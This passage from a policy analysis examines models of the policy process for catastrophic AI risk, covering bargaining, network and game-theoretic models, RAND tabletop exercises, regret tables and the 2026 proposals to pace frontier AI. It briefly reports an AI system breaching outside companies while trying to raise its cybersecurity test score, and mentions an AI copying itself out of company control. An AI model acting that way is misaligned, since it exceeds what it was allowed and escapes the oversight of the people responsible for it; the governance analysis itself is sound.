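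This advice conflicts to some extent with that of Larooij and Törnberg, who do not think expert judgement alone is enough to show that a model is valid. The conflict is smaller if the model's purpose is clear. Expert scrutiny can be enough when a group wants to find out where its members disagree or what a proposal would require, but a ministry that wants to know how many farms an outbreak will reach needs other evidence as well. Collaboration may also make people too confident, since those who helped to build a model have a reason to trust it whether or not it is accurate. Gilbert and colleagues report "unparalleled acceptance" of Silent Spread's conclusions, which shows that the process worked politically but not whether the forecast was accurate. They were also assessing their own projects, so an outside evaluation might be less favourable.

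Governments can find it hard to keep a model in use. Officials often need answers faster than modellers can supply them, and departments lack suitable ways to buy complex modelling or pay for its upkeep. Of the models that Gilbert and colleagues describe, only Exodis was still maintained in 2018. The ministry had used it during another outbreak in 2007 and kept using it to test changes to the rules. A model of the policy process would probably need updating more often, since each election can replace the actors and change what they want.

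## Using such models for catastrophic risks

Governments preparing for a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, have few or no earlier cases from which to build a model, whereas modellers of foot and mouth disease could study earlier outbreaks. Yet concern about such risks was one reason for building the 2022 network model.

### Which inputs survive

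The tests on European Union decisions used 162 issues. Suppose a researcher found only five past decisions that resembled a catastrophic one, and a model predicted all five correctly. This would prove little about the model's accuracy, because a method that is right only 55 per cent of the time would also predict all five about once in 20 attempts.

Some of the existing evidence is unavailable because companies hide what their systems can do and security agencies hide what they know about rivals. There are also few actors. Errors about individual legislators partly cancel out when several hundred of them vote, but not when one president or the heads of a few companies decide. An actor's stated position can become obsolete within months as new systems replace the ones it concerned. In a crisis, a small group may have to decide within days, without the usual consultations.

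Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that the bodies responsible for nuclear safety and pandemics learned to coordinate through decades of practice. AI incidents may be too severe, and leave too little time, for governments to learn this way. Such incidents are also harder to classify than a reactor accident or an outbreak. For example, an AI model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, and there is no agreement on how serious that would be.

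| Input to the earlier models | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Past decisions of the same kind | Very little, though decisions about related risks may help |
| Formal rules on votes and vetoes | Mostly intact, unless leaders use emergency powers |
| Actors' positions | Public statements, which can change within weeks |
| Salience | Hard to estimate in advance, because a disaster can change it overnight |
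| Contacts between actors | Joint letters, shared employers and lobbying records, but not private calls |
| Public opinion | Regular surveys |
| Costs and technical limits | Figures for current systems, which soon go out of date |

If a disaster makes every actor care as much as possible, salience drops out of the compromise formula, which still gives a prediction based on power and position. The lack of past decisions is a bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell whether the formula works in a crisis.

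### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories worked at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the number of signatures as 1,224 and points out that the letter asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

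According to the letter, competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. It also reports a possible focusing event. An AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test breached outside companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced his company to pause its own training.

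Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in a June essay for technical testing of frontier models, patterned on aviation safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further than the letter and proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

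Washington's first response was mostly negative. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium in September and put responsibility for safety on the companies. David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off approach, told the companies to go ahead without anyone's permission. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, calls a federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year", and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the companies' warnings as meeting political intransigence.

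By mid-November, after the elections, there was an appetite for strict regulation among members of the new Congress, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026). But any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who preferred light rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

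A modeller studying this decision could draw on many proposals. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. One from July would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A much stricter bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks it as comprehensive government control of advanced computing.

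### What three kinds of model would need

**A bargaining model** would need these positions on a scale. Their order is fairly clear:

1. Leave safety to the companies, as Johnson suggested.
2. Require audits and transparency reports, as in the House bill.
3. Require outside testing and a waiting period, and let the government block training, as in Amodei's plan.
4. Ban superintelligence, as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

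The distances between policy options on the scale are not clear. If one expert places the House bill at 25 out of 100 and another places it at 45, the predicted outcome changes even though no politician has changed their mind. A single scale may also not be enough, since a senator could support building the tools for a slowdown but oppose ever using them.

Formal power is easier to estimate. A bill must pass both chambers, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each. The companies have no votes, but they hold most of the technical information and can slow down without a law requiring it. With these inputs, a modeller could show whose agreement matters most, or look for possible trades, such as mandatory testing in return for an exemption from antitrust law. The compromise model cannot predict failure, so it could not show whether Congress will pass anything. Its weighted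 average is also harder to justify here, because an actor who wants no new rules may be content if no bill passes.

**A network model** would need data on who advises whom, what each person believes, and what would change their mind. The open letter records the opinions of 1,224 people at one moment, and Congress publishes the names of each bill's co-sponsors. Neither source shows who persuaded the signatories or which advisers the president listens to. A modeller could still explore whether an opinion spreads further when its first supporters work at several rival companies than when they all work at one. The answer would depend on how the modeller assumes people persuade each other. To study whether a law would pass, the modeller would also have to add Congress and the president's veto.

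**A language-model simulation** would need the text of the proposals, a profile of each actor and a record of events. Ideally, the model's training data would end before the letter appeared. The agents could write objections and amendments that the drafters had overlooked, and people could judge them. The agents' votes would be much less useful, because in the PolicyCast tests a language model given only a bill's text did worse than a rule based on where the bill came from.

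Another problem with simulating this decision is that several of the best language models come from companies whose leaders are among the actors. A simulation that uses Anthropic's model to judge a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive might be fair, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it. Researchers could at least repeat the simulation with rival companies' models and compare the results.

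### Games among developers, users and regulators

Existing models of AI governance are mostly more abstract than this. One group uses evolutionary game theory, in which individuals copy others who are doing better and don't have to be fully rational or well informed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applies it to three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or avoid it, developers either follow safety rules or cut corners, and regulators either enforce the rules or save the cost of enforcement.

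In the basic version, a regulator always does better by not enforcing. Enforcement costs money and brings in nothing, so regulators stop, developers cut corners, and users adopt the system only if even an unsafe one benefits them. Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward for catching unsafe developers. Let *x* be the share of users who trust AI and *y* the share of developers who follow the rules. If *c* is the cost of enforcement, *b* the reward and *v* the cost of punishing an offender, enforcement pays when

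*x* × (1 − *y*) × (*b* − *v*) > *c*.

In one set of simulations, *c* is 0.5 and *b* − *v* is 1.5, so regulators gain from enforcement only when *x* × (1 − *y*) exceeds one third. If all users trust AI, this requires more than a third of developers to be unsafe. If half of users trust it, more than two-thirds must be unsafe. If fewer than a third trust it, regulators never gain from enforcement.

Developers face a similar condition. Safety lowers their payoff by 0.5 and the penalty lowers it by 1.5, so when everyone uses AI, developers benefit from following the rules only while more than a third of regulators enforce them. The two conditions together produce a cycle. When regulators enforce the rules, developers switch to safe development, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch. Regulators then stop enforcing, unsafe development returns, and eventually regulators benefit from enforcing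 again.

The cycle can end if users know each regulator's reputation and trust AI only when the regulator is good. Regulators receive funding worth 4 when users adopt AI, and those that do not enforce now lose it. Enforcement costs 0.5, so regulators gain from it even if every developer is safe. In another set of simulations, it costs 5, which is more than the funding. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should build their own capacity to assess AI and help users recognize which regulators are reliable.

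One of their mathematical results appears to be wrong. For the case where unsafe AI harms users, they list a state with full trust, safe development and no enforcement as stable. But by their formula, a developer in that state gains 0.5 from cutting corners, so a few unsafe developers would soon multiply. The error does not affect the condition for enforcement or the cycle.

The game assumes that regulators are numerous, look after their own interests and copy their more successful colleagues. This is plausible for private audit firms, but less so for a single national agency with no colleagues to copy. The government only sets the rewards, and the game leaves out legislative debate and lobbying over them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) leaves out even more of this process by treating regulation as part of the rules of a game between users and developers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has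 language models play the parts, including the regulator's.

Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between companies or the competition between countries' regulators, and that researchers still need to test its predictions. The game's repeated cycle is also a problem for catastrophic risks, because regulators learn to enforce after unsafe developers appear, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

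### Role-play exercises

In role-play exercises, people make the decisions that a programmer would otherwise have to write rules for. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, participants play states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game assumes that these are the actors that matter and that competition between them drives events.

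*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three crisis exercises that RAND, an American research organization, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government lost most of its control.

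The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about the risks, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand and to have their own technical experts.

Some of these difficulties were part of the scenario. The organizers had decided that the state had funded the developer and that nobody could evaluate the model independently, so it is unsurprising that officials found both awkward. The time they lost over the threshold is more informative, because they could have agreed on one quickly.

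Two American series had similar designs. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

All the RAND exercises assume that a small group of senior people decides after discussion. That may be realistic for the first days of a crisis, but not for the months in which a legislature considers a new law. The participants know the work of government far better than a language model does, but they risk nothing by being wrong, and a few sessions cannot show how often real cabinets would make the same choice. Modellers could still use the officials' recorded choices in some sessions to write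 decision rules, then check the rules against the other sessions.

### Exploratory modelling and robust decision making

A government can also use a model without asking it for a forecast. Exploratory modelling means running a model under thousands of assumptions to find where a plan fails. Robust decision making uses the results to choose and improve plans, usually in these steps:

1. The people who have to decide list their possible policies, the outcomes they care about, and the uncertainties that could affect those outcomes.
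2. A program calculates how each policy performs under thousands of combinations of uncertain values.
3. A search method looks for conditions that many of the failures have in common.
4. The planners change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.
5. They choose signposts, events they can observe that would tell them to switch to another plan.

Mengesha contrasts this with predicting the future and then acting on the prediction. People who disagree about the forecast may never agree on a plan, and a plan that suits one forecast may fail if that forecast is wrong.

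Analysts often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. Suppose a government is choosing between two rules for AI developers. Under the fixed rule, developers always wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Under the conditional rule, they wait only if tests find a danger. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, and include both harm and missed benefits.

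| Future | Cost, fixed | Cost, conditional | Regret, fixed | Regret, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, reliable tests | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Slow progress, unreliable tests | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Fast progress, reliable tests | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Fast progress, unreliable tests | 50 | 90 | 0 | 40 |

The conditional rule is better in three of the four futures. If all four are equally likely, its average cost is slightly lower, at 36.25 against 37.5 for the fixed rule. But its largest regret is 40, compared with 20 for the fixed rule, so a government that wanted to avoid a very bad mistake would choose the fixed rule.

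People may find it easier to agree that the conditional rule fails when progress is fast and the tests miss a danger than to agree on how likely the last future is. This suggests a third policy, which starts with the conditional rule and switches to the fixed one if progress passes an agreed speed. If monitoring adds 2 to the cost in every future, the largest regret falls to 17. But this policy depends on noticing the change in time. If companies keep their progress secret and the switch never happens, the cost in the last future is 92 and the regret is 42.

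In this example, each rule takes effect exactly as its designers intended, but real policies often do not. A legislature may weaken a rule, take two years to pass it, or repeal it after an election. A model of the policy process could add such delays and reversals to the futures, much as the climate–social model sampled many policy paths. This is easier than predicting a vote, because the planners need only a reasonable range of delays to find out how long a delay their plan can tolerate.

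A 2026 proposal describes a model of this kind for AI governance. It would generate tens of thousands of futures from combinations of events, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the destruction or capture of Taiwan's chip factories, and a change of government in Washington. Think tanks could adapt the model to test their own strategies, alone or with a consultancy. They would prepare bills, briefings and contacts in advance for situations in which their main plan fails, and use them when they see signs that such a situation is developing.

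The proposal presents exploratory modelling as a neglected method in AI governance and has no results yet. It acknowledges that think tanks might not have time to use the program, and that secrecy can delay a signpost until action is needed, leaving no time to prepare.

### Twenty options in five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank concerned with European policy, has tested policies in a similar spirit but without a simulation. CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses five scenarios:

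- **Plateau**, in which progress slows
- **Big AI**, in which a few companies dominate
- **Arms Race**, between the United States and China
- **Diplomacy**, in which a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international cooperation
- **Takeoff**, in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

Evaluators rated more than 40 policies for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also said how confident they were in each and voted for their top ten. CFG kept 20, including hiring AI experts into government at near-industry pay and funding research on AI safety.

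This method is quick and easy to follow, but its results are expert opinions, and five scenarios leave out most combinations of events. CFG warns governments not to pick single items from the list because the policies depend on one another. For example, a publicly run AI laboratory would need the computing centres proposed in another item. But the evaluators rated the policies one at a time, and 20 policies can form more than a million combinations. If someone first wrote down how the policies affect each other, a program could search these combinations for smaller packages that still work.

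The ratings also show where models of the policy process might be useful. CFG rates a single European capital market as very urgent, very difficult and low in political tractability. A bargaining model could break the tractability rating down into which governments object, how strongly, and what they might accept in exchange. Capital market rules also resemble the ordinary EU decisions that researchers have tested such models on.

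### Shared response plans

Mengesha, who programmed the 2022 network model, now argues for collecting decision rules from the actors themselves. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and contain few plans for coordinating with others when prevention fails, so the important conversations might first take place during a crisis.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside for it. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. To discourage empty promises, a participant might have to post a bond, which it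 would lose if it failed to act.

The registry would give computer models some of the inputs that are missing because of secrecy and the lack of past cases. A simple program could then work out the consequences of many plans at once. For instance, Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If three companies filed plans with the same clause, one breach by a fourth could release all three from their safeguards, which no single plan would show.

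Mengesha warns that the registry could fail if the scenarios are too narrow, if organizations file impressive plans they cannot carry out, if everyone becomes overconfident, or if companies or officials gain control of the scenario list. Mengesha replies that an imperfect system now would do more good than a perfect one later, and that the registry could start with a few willing participants in one country. This is reasonable if the early version improves coordination, which regular exercises could test, but a version that mainly produces paperwork might delay something better.

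### Objections and replies

Every number in a table of regrets is a judgement, although the table can look like a measurement. In the example above, lowering the highest cost from 90 to 65 reduces the conditional rule's largest regret to 15 and reverses the choice. Supporters of exploratory modelling reply that analysts should vary these numbers and report when the choice changes. This answers much of the objection, but analysts cannot test the effect of a process that nobody thought to include in the model.

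Sharing a model can spread its mistakes. Suppose that each of three think tanks has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking some danger. If they work independently, all three will overlook it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they rely only on a shared model that has a 20 per cent chance of leaving the danger out, all three will overlook it 20 per cent of the time. The 2026 proposal says the benefits outweigh this risk, and suggests that think tanks coordinate to reduce it. A safer arrangement would be to share data and software but have separate teams write the main assumptions.

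Lobbyists could use these models to find out which officials to approach first, or they could choose assumptions that favour their client and present the result as neutral analysis. Publishing a model makes the first use easier, but it makes the second harder because opponents can rerun the model with other assumptions. The 2026 proposal raises the possibility that AI companies would use an open model to outmanoeuvre safety groups. But a large company can pay for its own model, so secrecy would probably hurt smaller groups more. Mengesha suggests a compromise for the registry, in which the scenarios are widely available but only the participants and the authority see the detailed plans.

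Finally, people may change their behaviour when they read a forecast. Suppose an AI bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast, but each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point, because opponents work harder when the bill looks more likely to pass. A published forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong because it would reduce the chance to 30 per cent, while a forecast of 40 per cent would reduce the chance to 40 per cent and so be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, an election forecaster can find a number that remains correct after publication. To find it, the forecaster must know how people will react, and nobody knows how they will react to forecasts of decisions about frontier AI.

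Researchers who only want to test a model can avoid this effect by leaving a dated forecast with a third party and publishing it after the decision. This does not help a government that needs advice before the decision. Shared response plans avoid the problem differently, because participants are supposed to change their plans after reading one another's.
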